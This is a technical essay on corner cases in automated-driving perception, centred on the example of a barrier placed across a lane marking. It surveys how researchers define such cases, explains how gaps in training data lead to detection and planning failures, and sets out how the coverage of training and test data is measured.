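*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts Bolte's definition and sorts corner cases into five levels, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect. The right-hand column of the table adds a version of the barrier scene for each level.

| Level | What is unusual | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Version with a barrier |
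|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or many pixels have misleading values | Sunlight overexposes the image at the end of a tunnel | Low sun hides the barrier from the camera |
| Domain | The whole setting looks different | A car from continental Europe arrives in Great Britain, where traffic keeps left | The car enters a country with differently coloured barriers |
| Object | An object is of an unknown kind | A bear stands in a residential street | The barrier is of a type that the network has never learned |
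| Scene | Known objects appear in an unusual place or number | A storm has blown a tree onto a city street | The barrier stands across the line |
| Scenario | Events over several frames are risky or unfamiliar | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer | Workers drag the barrier into the lane as the car approaches |

At the scene level, Breitenstein and colleagues distinguish a *contextual anomaly*, a known object in an unusual location, from a *collective anomaly*, known objects in unusual numbers. The barrier across the line is a contextual anomaly, and their closest example to it is a set of traffic cones left in the street after an oil spill has been cleared. Their example of a collective anomaly is a junction with a large construction site and many extra signs, so one set of roadworks can belong to both types.

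The examples cover more than the definition does. Overexposure and a switch to left-hand traffic are not objects, and the scenario level includes "risky scenarios" that the training data does contain, such as overtaking a cyclist. The examples all involve a departure from normal traffic or a risk of collision, and people can disagree about what counts as either.

Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the camera-based scheme to radar and lidar. They also added a category for corner cases that arise from the learning method or the distribution of the data. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving*, summarise the result as four layers:

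- The *sensor layer* contains problems with the measurement itself, such as dead pixels.
- The *content layer* contains unfamiliar settings, unknown objects and unusual scenes.
- The *temporal layer* contains cases that unfold over several frames, such as a pedestrian who disappears behind a car and reappears.
- The *method layer* contains cases in which a model reaches its limits, for example because incomplete training data left it with too little knowledge.

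A barrier across the line belongs to the content layer whether or not any car has trouble with it. It belongs to the method layer only if a particular network fails on it because of something in the network or its data. Showing this requires evidence about the model, whereas a photograph of the scene is enough for the content layer. The public records of the Tesla and Waymo incidents contain plenty of evidence about the scenes but very little about the models.

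Bogdoll and colleagues want descriptions of corner cases that software can read, so that developers can search datasets for them or generate new ones. Their sample entry for a glare scene lists the level, the type of anomaly, the season, the position of the sun, the visibility and the road users. A barrier entry in the same style might read "scene level, contextual anomaly, barrier stationary, lane marking visible". That would omit the important fact that the barrier crosses the marking the car is following. An *ontology*, a formal description of things and the relations between them, could include it.

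Bogdoll and colleagues also point out that corner cases are difficult to describe within an operational design domain, because many lie outside the domain by definition. For example, if a highway feature excludes construction, a list of situations drawn from its stated conditions would never include the barrier.

### Low probability under the training data

The schemes above depend on people deciding what looks unusual. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, replace that judgement with a comparison against the training set. Let $D_O$ be the set of training observations and their labels, and let $P_{D_O}$ be the resulting probability distribution. A new observation $\tilde{x}$ with the correct label $\tilde{y}$ is a corner case if and only if

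$$P_{D_O}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) \approx 0.$$

The observation is what a sensor recorded, so the same street scene can be a corner case for a camera and an ordinary one for lidar. The label depends on the task; for segmentation, it is the class of every pixel.

Schmidt and colleagues then define two special cases. Their formulas use the marginal distributions $P_X$, which covers observations without their labels, and $P_Y$, which covers labels alone. In a *semantic corner case*, something new appears in part of an otherwise familiar image:

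$$P_Y(\tilde{y}) \approx 0, \qquad P_X(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{part}}) \approx 0, \qquad P_X(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{whole}}) > 0.$$

A *covariate corner case* affects the whole image, while its contents still have familiar labels:

$$P_X(\tilde{x}) \approx 0, \qquad P_Y(\tilde{y}) > 0.$$

Schmidt and colleagues illustrate semantic and covariate corner cases with Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes from 50 cities that contains no aeroplanes or bad weather. For a network trained on it, an aeroplane in an ordinary street is a semantic corner case, and thick fog over familiar cars and houses is a covariate one.

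The formulas need some interpretation. Two photographs of the same road almost never match pixel for pixel, so nearly every new image would have probability zero if only exact copies of training images counted. The definition therefore needs some measure of similarity, and Schmidt and colleagues' detector compares images by a network's internal features instead of their pixels. In the semantic formula, the term for the whole image has to refer to its general appearance, such as the lighting and the type of street, because a whole image cannot be more probable than one of its parts. The formulas also give no cut-off for "approximately zero". Schmidt and colleagues treat light fog as only slightly different from the training data and note that it did little harm to segmentation.

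The barrier fits the general definition if the training data contains nothing like it, but the special cases are harder to apply. On a dry, sunny motorway, the image as a whole looks ordinary, so the barrier is not a covariate corner case. If the training data includes barriers in other places, the label is not new either, which seems to rule out a semantic corner case.

Suppose a training set has one million frames. Barriers appear in 10,000 of them, and a lane line that the car is following appears in 800,000, but no frame shows a barrier across such a line. A developer who checked for barriers and lane lines separately would not notice that the combination is missing.

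This is an *unseen arrangement*, meaning familiar objects in a spatial relation that the training data did not show. It resembles a contextual anomaly, but it is defined relative to a particular network's training data. Breitenstein and colleagues list a car parked on the pavement as a contextual anomaly, but it is not an unseen arrangement for a network trained on data from a city where people routinely park that way.

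The barrier could still count as a semantic corner case if the label is taken to be the complete map of pixel classes, since that map would be new. Schmidt and colleagues assign scene-level anomalies to the semantic type, but they add a condition about the model.

### Whether an object's place matters

A known object in an odd place behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, but is "no corner case at all" if the model is *location-invariant*, meaning that it recognises a pattern equally well wherever it appears in the image. Convolutional networks have this property to a considerable degree, so one that recognises a barrier on the hard shoulder should also recognise an identical-looking barrier in the lane.

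A real barrier is no longer "identical-looking" when it is moved from the roadside to across the lane. A roadside barrier runs in the direction of travel, so the camera sees it at a sharp angle, whereas a barrier across the lane faces the camera. This new view may itself be missing from the training data.

The surroundings can also matter, because segmentation networks use the area around a pixel to decide its class. Bolte and colleagues call the right amount of this context crucial. A barrier with grass behind it is therefore a different input from a barrier with a painted line disappearing beneath it. Location invariance guarantees the same response only when the surroundings move with the barrier. Still, a detector trained on barriers from many angles and against many backgrounds would probably recognise this one, so the remark is reasonable for object recognition.

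Schmidt and colleagues' remark doesn't carry over to the other outputs of a driving system. A lane detector outputs the course of the line, and recognising the barrier adds nothing to that output. A network that outputs a path must take the barrier's location into account, because the car should continue past a barrier on the shoulder but stop or change lanes for one in front of it. For such a network, the barrier can be a corner case even if an object detector would find it easily. Schmidt and colleagues limit their definition to the perception of individual samples and exclude situations that mainly require different behaviour, so the barrier doesn't refute their remark. But it does show that the remark isn't enough to determine whether a complete driving system has a gap in its data.

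Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, gives a similar example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He says any respectable training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person rests a hand on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker holds the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns it to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, but the correct behaviour depends on how they relate.

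### Edge cases, anomalies, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

Writers often use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably, but some standards separate them. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible parameter value, which excludes the barrier across lane markings. An earlier paper by Koopman defined edge cases as rare and needing special design attention. As quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), that paper defines corner cases as combinations of normal operating parameters, not all of which are edge cases. Rain, darkness and oncoming headlights together would be a corner case but not an edge case, because drivers meet that combination all winter.

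Koopman's newer essay instead defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, even if it is common on the road. The trade press tends to judge by how common something is on the road. Tech Brew (2026) wrote that the trouble Waymo's cars have had around school buses isn't classed as an edge case, because meeting a school bus is relatively common. By Koopman's newer definition, it would be one if the training data held too few school buses.

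*Anomaly* and *novelty* are terms from statistics and machine learning. Bolte and colleagues use "anomaly" for a departure from expected normal behaviour and "novelty" for a departure from the data seen so far. An *out-of-distribution input* is unlike those the training distribution produces. For each term, the table gives a scene that fits it but does not fit a neighbouring term.

| Term | Scene that fits | Neighbouring term that does not fit |
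|---|---|---|
| Corner case | A barrier crosses the followed line on a dry, sunny day, and the training data has no such scene | Edge case in BSI's sense, because no single value is rare |
| Edge case in BSI's sense | Hail falls unusually hard, but the developer has recorded a lot of such hail | Corner case, because the training data has many examples |
| Anomaly | A car drives the wrong way along a motorway, as in many staged training recordings | Novelty, because the data already contains it |
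| Novelty | A car joins a motorway, which its training data never showed | Anomaly, because joining a motorway is normal |
| Out-of-distribution input | A network trained only on continental roads processes British traffic | Edge case in BSI's sense, because driving on the left is not rare in Britain |

Bolte and colleagues write that every anomaly is also a novelty. That is true if the training data contains only normal driving, but the staged recordings in the table break this assumption.

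An input can also be absent from the training data without being out-of-distribution. Koopman compares this to learning lottery odds from a million tickets, which would probably include no grand prize even though grand prizes are part of the lottery. If a developer's recording cars encountered roadworks at the normal rate but by chance never met a barrier across lane markings, that scene is rare but still within the training distribution. If the developer kept the cars out of roadworks, the scene is out-of-distribution.

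The difference affects the remedy, because driving the same routes for longer would eventually capture the barrier scene if the cars already visit roadworks, but not if they avoid them. Avoiding roadworks can also create less obvious gaps. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

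Schmidt and colleagues' definition does not distinguish between the two kinds of absence, because it compares an input with the collected data and not with the process that produced the data.

### Objections to the definitions

Schmidt and colleagues object that definitions by example are subjective. They point out that such schemes count a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operated exclusively in traffic jams. They also argue that individual categories cannot cover the endless variety of road scenes. Breitenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible corner cases is infinite, so the disagreement is mostly about what a list of examples is for. They intend theirs to be used much like instructions for making recordings. It works well for that purpose because a crew can set up "a barrier across the left lane line" from the description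 alone, but could not follow an instruction to record an image of low probability.

If corner cases are defined by the training data, a barrier across lane markings can be a corner case for one company and an ordinary scene for another, and its status can change when a developer adds recordings. This suits a developer deciding what to record next, but it is a serious drawback for a regulator or crash investigator, who would need access to the training set to tell whether a scene was a corner case.

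It is also unclear when a scene stops being a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues write that data is no longer a corner case once it is in the training set. On this view, a photograph of a barrier across a lane line stops being a corner case when a developer adds it to the set. But the network may well still fail on similar scenes, since one frame among a million barely affects the training loss.

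The more serious objection is that probability doesn't measure danger. An aeroplane high above the street is a corner case for a network trained on Cityscapes, but Bolte and colleagues use almost the same scene as an example of something irrelevant. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (2023) equates corner cases with critical driving events, and *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, 2023) argues that purely visual measures of relevance do not reflect how critical a situation is. Koopman also argues that risk matters more than frequency.

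Danger alone is too broad a criterion for corner cases. Overtaking a cyclist is risky on every trip, but a training set may contain thousands of examples. Danger can also be too narrow a criterion if it refers only to emergencies. Connected Automated Driving uses "critical scenario" only for situations where the system must make an emergency manoeuvre or react to a system failure. A car that recognises a barrier across the lane markings from 200 metres away can change lanes smoothly, so the scene becomes critical in this sense only after the system has failed to react in time.

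Koopman goes furthest in tying mistakes to data. He writes that, unless equipment is defective, an automated vehicle that makes a mistake has "by definition" encountered something it was under-trained on. He expects some readers to object, and the Mountain View crash suggests why. The emergency braking, designed to respond only to vehicles, did not react to an attenuator, and Koopman's definition would count even that as a lack of training. If every mistake is a data gap by definition, investigators could not conclude from any crash record that design scope or a planning rule was responsible instead.

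The most useful definition of a corner case is a rare, safety-relevant situation with few or no examples in the training data. This definition does not depend on whether the car fails, since a car may handle a corner case correctly and may also crash in a situation that its data covered well. A barrier across a lane marking is plainly safety-relevant, but whether the training data holds enough examples of it depends on the dataset. A developer can find out only by counting how often barriers lie across lane markings, as well as how often each appears.

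## How missing examples lead to wrong outputs

Suppose the million-frame training set, with barriers in 10,000 frames and a lane line that the car follows in 800,000, now contains one frame in which a barrier stands across the line. A car trained on this set could still drive into the next such barrier because weaknesses in training, lane detection, object detection and planning can combine. No public crash record documents all of these weaknesses combining, but experiments provide evidence for most of them.

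### Averaged loss

A network that fails only on the barrier frame has an error rate of one in a million. Correcting that failure would lower the rate by 0.0001 percentage points, so the failure has very little influence on training.

Cross-entropy loss gives extra weight to confident mistakes. If the network gives the right answer a probability of 1% on the barrier frame, that frame adds as much loss as about 460 frames on which it gives 99%, but there are nearly a million of those. Suppose a change in the weights removed all the loss on the barrier frame but added 0.00001 to the loss on every other frame. The loss would fall by about 4.6 on the barrier frame and rise by a total of about 10 on the others, so the average loss would increase.

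Training also uses a rare frame only occasionally. In *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) trained a lane detector on 88,880 images, using 60,000 weight updates of 12 images each. That is about eight passes through the data, so each image directly affected only about eight updates. The thousands of updates in between can easily undo what one unusual image changed.

A large network may still get the frame right by memorising it. This brings the training error to zero but doesn't necessarily help on the road, because the network may have memorised something specific to that image, such as a bridge in the background.

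Developers can give some parts of the training data more weight than others. Pan and colleagues multiplied the loss for background pixels by 0.4 because background takes up far more of an image than lane markings do. But someone has to notice an imbalance before correcting it, and separate counts of barriers and lane markings would not show how rarely the two appear together.

### The painted line as a shortcut

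*Shortcut learning* happens when a network bases its output on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. In the hypothetical set, the path along the lane line is almost always clear of barriers. A network that outputs a path could learn to check for barriers or just follow the line. Barriers make line-following a worse match for the human driver's path in only one of the 800,000 frames, so the data provides almost no basis for learning the safer strategy.

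In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) used the CARLA simulator to look for shortcuts in seven recent driving models. They built 100 pairs of short routes. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a change absent from the models' training data, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. The difference between the two scores therefore measures the effect of the change. On average, the success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones.

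Construction sites produced some of the clearest shortcuts. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the success rate with a driving score that penalises infractions. The score of TransFuser++, which uses a camera and lidar, fell from 33 to 0 when the researchers removed the main warning sign from the site. The score of PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones and left the sign. PlanT receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor detection cannot explain its failure. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones rather than a blocked lane. On another route, it swerved around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a construction cone would.

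These shortcuts involve signs and cones, so they are only indirect evidence that a network would rely on a painted line. The models' behavior when the familiar cues were missing is more directly relevant. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that the models typically kept following the lane instead of stopping or waiting.

### Lines that continue behind obstacles

Other vehicles often hide lane markings in heavy traffic, so a useful lane detector has to infer where the hidden parts run. This inference can also lead it to draw a line through a barrier.

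CULane, the dataset that Pan and colleagues published with their detector, contains 133,235 frames from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing. Annotators drew each lane marking as a smooth curve. Where a vehicle covered the marking or the paint had worn away, they continued the curve based on the visible surroundings. Detectors trained on these labels are therefore explicitly taught to continue a lane marking through a bus that covers it.

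A barrier across the lane also interrupts a visible line. A network that has learned to continue lines across interruptions in general will probably do so here too. The resulting curve becomes dangerous when the planner treats it as the edge of an open lane and no other part of the system detects the barrier. When the obstacle is a bus, the object detector normally detects it.

A network's design can strengthen this tendency. Pan and colleagues' network passes information between neighbouring rows and columns of its internal image, so evidence from visible paint can spread to places where the paint is hidden. This addition raised the detector's F1 score, which combines missed and false lines in a single number, from 63.2 to 71.6 under the stricter of two matching rules. Once the network predicts that a marking exists, the software finds the marking's most likely position in every twentieth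 row of pixels and joins these positions with a smooth curve. A row that shows only the barrier still has a most likely position, so the line does not end there.

However, under another CULane rule, annotators did not draw lanes on the far side of a barrier, because Pan and colleagues hoped that the detector would learn to distinguish barriers. This rule makes most sense for a barrier that runs along the road and separates two carriageways. For a barrier across the lane, the two rules conflict, since one continues the line past the barrier and the other ends it there. The detector's output may depend on whether the barrier looks more like a vehicle or like the roadside barriers in the data.

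Newer lane detectors are better at recovering hidden lines. *SIGMA-Lane* (2026) describes a video model that uses a mask of obstacles to limit how much hidden regions disturb its memory of earlier frames. In moderately and heavily obstructed frames, its lines overlapped the true ones more than those of an earlier model, OMR, by 0.028 in mean intersection over union. In lightly obstructed frames, the two were about equal. This test measures how completely a model draws hidden lines, so a higher score is not evidence that the model would notice a closed lane. If the mask covered a barrier, it might even help the model draw the line behind it.

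A detector can also mistake an obstacle for a line. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested lane detectors on 14 kinds of simulated disturbance, including tyre marks, shadows, guard rails and vehicles that cover the markings. The training images contained none of these disturbances. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average and F1 by 10.49%. In closed-loop simulation, the disturbances led OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, to make wrong decisions that ended in crashes.

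None of the 14 kinds is a barrier across a lane marking, but a diagonal row of barriers has long, straight edges much like a guard rail's. A detector that mistook the base of the row for a new lane edge could, by luck, guide the car around the closure.

### Forced choice and false confidence

While the lane detector draws its line, other networks try to identify the barrier. The last layer of a standard classifier gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

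$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts a network's class scores into probabilities using only the differences between the scores. A segmentation network with three classes, road, car and pedestrian, might give a patch of clean asphalt scores of 12, 7 and 6. It might give a patch of an unfamiliar grey barrier, which matches no class well, scores of 2, −3 and −4. Both patches are classified as road with a probability of 99.1%, because the differences are the same. The barrier's low scores indicated a poor match, but softmax discards that information.

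An object detector can avoid the choice by treating a region as background. However, objects outside the class list usually count as background during training, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) mention in *CODA*. If the developer left barriers off the list, the correct output for each of the 10,000 frames with barriers has no rectangle around them. More such frames would train the detector more thoroughly to ignore barriers.

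Even for objects on the list, an unusual view can cause an error. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Strike (with) a Pose* with Inception-v3, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes. They obtained detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, and rendered them against a plain background. In ordinary views, the classifier was right 83% of the time. They then rotated and moved the objects at random, and for the median object the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the images. It labelled the fire truck a school bus in one pose and a fireboat in another, each with 98% confidence.

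The 3.09% does not estimate how often a car would fail on the road, because many of the random poses rarely occur in traffic, such as vehicles upside down or very far away. The classifier's median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for correct ones, so confidence was of some use and the confident mistakes were not typical. But starting from a view that the classifier recognised, a turn of about 10 degrees around the vertical axis was sometimes enough to cause a mistake. A barrier across the lane is turned about 90 degrees from one along the roadside.

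### Detectors on rare road objects

Li and colleagues' CODA dataset tests object detectors on real photographs of rare obstacles, taken from three existing collections recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. Each obstacle blocks a possible path of the car, or is about to, and is either outside the usual classes or an unusual example of one. The dataset's 1,500 scenes contain 5,937 such objects, most of which are traffic cones or barriers. This makes CODA unusually relevant to barriers across lane markings, although it tests only whether a detector finds the object, not whether the object crosses a line.

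The main measure is *average recall*, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, averaged over several thresholds for how closely its rectangle must fit the object. An object counts as found in the "all rare objects" column even if the detector names it incorrectly.

| Detector | Training data | Recall on that collection's own test images | Recall on all rare objects in CODA | Recall on CODA's common classes |
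|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 28.7% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN with a Swin backbone | Waymo | 49.0% | 5.4% | 21.8% |

The best detector's recall was 12.8%. Loosely fitting bounding boxes explain only part of this, because recall was only 23.2% even when a 50% overlap counted as a detection.

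Much of the fall in performance comes from fixed class lists. More than 90% of the objects belong to classes outside the usual lists, so a conventional detector has no label for them. Detectors trained on BDD100K did best on these objects, which Li and colleagues attribute to its longer list of classes. Adding an "unknown" class did not solve the problem. ORE, a detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as unknown, found only 3.4% of the objects from new classes.

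The detectors also did badly on cars, pedestrians and other common classes, and a missing label cannot explain those errors. Some of these objects were unusual examples of their class, and some of the poor performance must come from the change of country and camera.

The way Li and colleagues selected the images lowers the scores further. For the largest part of CODA, they used software to search about a million scenes for candidates. The software located solid objects with lidar, then discarded those that an existing detector recognised. This selected for objects that are hard for detectors, so 12.8% is not the share of all road obstacles that a detector would find. The software also discarded objects in regions that a segmentation network had labelled as wall or fence, so it could have removed a barrier mistaken for a fence before any person looked at it.

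These detectors date from 2022 or earlier, though researchers still use the results. *VLM-C4L* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) takes the scores of the Waymo-trained detectors as the starting point for its work on fine-tuning. The scores also come from single images, whereas a moving car records an obstacle in many frames as it approaches. A production system that misses the barrier at 150 metres may detect it at 80, though that may not leave enough room to stop.

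### From a weak signal to a collision

The object detector may respond only weakly to the barrier. Rarity alone can have this effect, even in a network that estimates probabilities perfectly. Suppose the network has learned that such a barrier appears in one frame in a million, and the observed pixels are 1,000 times as likely if a barrier is present as if the road is open. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a barrier are then about 1 to 1,000. That estimate is reasonable, but a planner that brakes only above 50% would not brake unless the evidence were about a thousand times stronger.

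Fusion can weaken the signal further or rescue it. Suppose the camera network gives a 10% probability that something occupies the space ahead, while lidar gives 70%. If the software starts from even odds and treats the two sensors as independent, it multiplies their odds:

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.26$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 21%, so the camera's error outweighs a correct lidar reading. With a lidar reading of 99%, the same calculation gives about 92%.

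The planner then compares the risk of a collision with the penalty for leaving the lane. A very simple planner might assign 100 penalty points to a collision and 30 to crossing a lane line. At a 21% obstacle probability, staying in the lane has an expected penalty of 21 points, so the car stays and hits the barrier. At 92%, the expected penalty is 92 points and the car leaves the lane. A developer can prevent the collision by making its penalty much higher, but the car will then swerve or brake for more obstacles that do not exist.

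Software can also lose track of an obstacle it has already detected. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus. It detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front half, and it ran into the rear. Because the fault was in the tracking software, training the detector on more pictures of buses would not have fixed it.

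Koopman and Widen also summarise ISO 21448, a safety standard that distinguishes technical limitations from incomplete specifications. Under the standard, the barrier would be a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that exposes either kind of weakness. A detector that responds too weakly to the barrier has a technical limitation. The specification is incomplete if nobody specified what the planner should do when a lane is blocked.

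A planner that learns from examples can have its own gaps. In one group of *Fail2Drive* routes, trucks, vans or hay bales block the entire road, and the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until they are gone. PlanT 2.0 scored 69.5% lower on these routes than on the matching open road, even though the simulator gave it the position of every object. TransFuser++ scored 26.7% lower. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed.

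This is probably the strongest experimental evidence that detecting an obstacle isn't enough, but the size of the fall needs careful interpretation. The matching routes had no obstacle, and the models' training had included only obstacles that a car can get past. The models therefore lacked examples of both waiting and fully blocked roads, and the comparison doesn't show how much each gap contributed to the fall.

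Other routes better isolate the effect of unfamiliar objects. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed new kinds of obstacle in the lane, the four strongest models scored only between 11 and 23. TransFuser++ failed to draw a rectangle around one large obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. But scores fell by only 7.2% on average when the right response was to slow down or stop, for example when an animal crossed the road instead of a pedestrian. Perception errors were also sometimes harmless. When cars were parked at odd angles, TransFuser++ often reported the usual parking angle instead of the true one, yet sometimes still steered around the car.

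Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. CARLA's images are only partly realistic, and the seven models learned from few simulated scenes, so they are more likely to overfit to particular cones and signs than models trained on a company's fleet data. Production cars may also have maps, additional sensors and separate emergency braking. A score of zero in CARLA therefore doesn't mean that a Waymo or a Tesla would hit the same obstacle. The researchers also tested a rule-based planner with perfect information, which succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes. They had extended its rules to cover the new situations, so its success shows that the routes can be completed, but not that hand-written rules handle surprises better.

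### Large pretrained models

Some recent driving models build on *vision-language models*, which are networks trained on very large collections of images and text. These collections probably include many photographs of closed roads, so a barrier across a lane marking may be less unusual for such a network than for one trained only on a developer's recordings.

Some results in *Fail2Drive* support this. SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model and a single camera, fell only from 76 to 56 on the altered construction sites, where TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0 fell to zero after losing a single cue. Orion, which includes a large language model, had the smallest fall in success rate of the seven models, 11.5%. However, Orion succeeded on only 52% of the familiar routes, and percentage changes are erratic for models that drive poorly. For example, Orion's score rose by 47.9% on unfamiliar versions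 of the routes that required steering around something.

Zhang and colleagues also found that vision-language driving models gave slightly worse answers to questions about the disturbed scenes, with a 2.03% drop in quality as graded by another language model. This decline is smaller than the lane detectors', but the two aren't really comparable because grading written answers is very different from measuring the position of a line.

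Other results go against the idea. Over all routes, SimLingo's combined score fell by 23.1%, the largest drop of any model that drives from sensor data. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, its score dropped from 98 to 20, and it collided in 87% of cases. Its language output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. On a route blocked by a wall with a photograph of a road on it, SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road. The other three strong models, including TransFuser++, which uses lidar, also scored zero on the wall routes. Pretraining therefore neither caused nor prevented this failure.

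Pretrained models can also miss familiar objects in unexpected places. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested this on everyday photographs rather than road scenes. They asked four vision-language models 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field. The models' F1 scores were between 96 and 100. When the researchers asked about less expected objects that were present in the same pictures, or plausible objects that were absent, the scores fell to between 58 and 61, with GPT-5 at 61. In one example, GPT-5 failed to recognise a train in an office.

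Li and colleagues explain this as a conflict between the object and its surroundings. When the object's pixels give only weak evidence, the model's answer follows what usually appears in such a scene. They rule out ordinary visual difficulty because both tests used the same pictures. This reasoning is not fully convincing, since the questions were about different objects, and the new ones may have been smaller or harder to see.

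Their larger benchmark has 2,000 questions and deliberately asks about objects that take up relatively little of the picture. The best model there scored about 80. Two *open-vocabulary detectors*, which search for any object the user names, scored about 72. These detectors aren't limited to a fixed list of classes, but the user still has to ask for a barrier. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

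If the same explanation applies to driving, a pretrained model should easily detect a large barrier close to the car. It would be more likely to miss a distant barrier on an otherwise open motorway, where the barrier looks small in the image but the car still has time to change lanes smoothly.

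## How coverage of training and test data is measured

The *coverage* of a dataset is the share of situations on a given list that appear in the data. It therefore depends on the list as much as on the data. For example, a million frames can include every kind of weather on a developer's list and still contain no barrier across a lane marking.

Training and test data also need different amounts of coverage. One test frame with a barrier across a lane marking can show that a network fails on such a scene, but adding one such frame to the training set will rarely correct the failure. A developer may therefore accept a single example of each situation in the test set but want hundreds in the training set.

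### Combinations of attributes

The simplest measures describe each scene by a list of attributes, each with a few possible values. BDD100K, a public driving dataset, labels images with the weather, the time of day and the type of place, such as a highway, a tunnel or a petrol station.

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) argue in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that developers should specify such attributes of a test set before collecting it. In their example, 40% of the images show fine weather by day, 30% fine weather by night, 20% rain by day and 10% rain by night. Each condition can have its own required accuracy. They object to the usual practice of splitting one collection into training and test data, because nobody then knows how well the test set matches the roads where the car will drive.

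Target shares of this kind make a test set *representative*, but a representative set can easily lack a scene as rare as a barrier across the followed line. A test set built for coverage needs at least one such scene, and its average score then no longer estimates average performance on the road. A developer who wants both coverage and that estimate needs two test sets or a way to reweight one.

Kuwajima and colleagues also suggest that coverage could be measured against CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 hazards for computer vision. A test set would have full coverage if it contained an example of every hazard in the catalogue. People entered these hazards by hand, so a test set could score 100% and still lack a hazard that nobody thought of.

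Checking one attribute at a time is cheap, but it misses combinations. Suppose a developer describes scenes by 10 attributes with five values each. The number of combinations of $k$ attributes is

$$\binom{10}{k} \times 5^k.$$

Each scene contains 45 pairs of values, so covering all 1,125 pairs requires at least 1,125 / 45 = 25 scenes. The last column of the table gives this lower limit. The real minimum can be higher because different scenes can contain the same pairs.

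| What the dataset must contain | Combinations | Fewest scenes that could suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of values | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple of values | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every full combination of all 10 attributes | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The main argument for testing only pairs or triples of conditions comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that most of the failures they examined depended on only one or two input conditions, and none on more than six. This may not hold for neural networks, whose output depends on thousands of pixels at once.

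### Projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned this counting into a score for driving data. The developer chooses $k$, the number of attributes to consider together. Every possible combination of values for $k$ attributes is a cell $c$, which holds $n_c$ images and should hold at least $w_c$. The *k-projection coverage* is

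$$\mathrm{cov}^k = \frac{\sum_c \min(n_c, w_c)}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

Images beyond the required number do not raise the score, even if they are ten thousand more frames of a sunny, empty motorway. The required number is usually the product of the weights of the individual values. If "night" and "barrier present" each have a weight of 3, the dataset needs nine images of barriers at night.

The choice of $k$ greatly affects the score. In one example, Cheng and colleagues sort six images by three attributes with three values each, and give every value a weight of 2. Three images have identical values, two others match each other, and the sixth differs from the rest. Coverage is 83% for single values and 17% for pairs. The same formula gives about 3% for triples.

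A developer can also exclude impossible combinations, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, because no dataset could reach 100% coverage if they were counted.

For 20 attributes with three values each, Cheng and colleagues count 1,710 pairs, compared with 3,486,784,401 full combinations. (They give 10,260 triples, but their formula produces 30,780.) Finding the smallest set of scenes that fills the empty cells is still computationally hard in general, so their software chooses scenes one at a time. It uses integer programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the scene that fills the most empty cells.

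Cheng and colleagues tried the software on images for a camera system that detects the car ahead. The six attributes were the weather, the curvature of the lane, the number of lanes, the car's own lane, the presence of a car ahead, and the presence of an oncoming car. Starting from five images, the software specified six more, which the researchers produced in the CARLA simulator. The 11 images contained all 69 possible pairs of values, although they included at most 11 of the 72 possible full combinations. The trial shows that the method can cover every pair with few images, but the researchers did not measure whether the added images exposed more failures or improved the detector.

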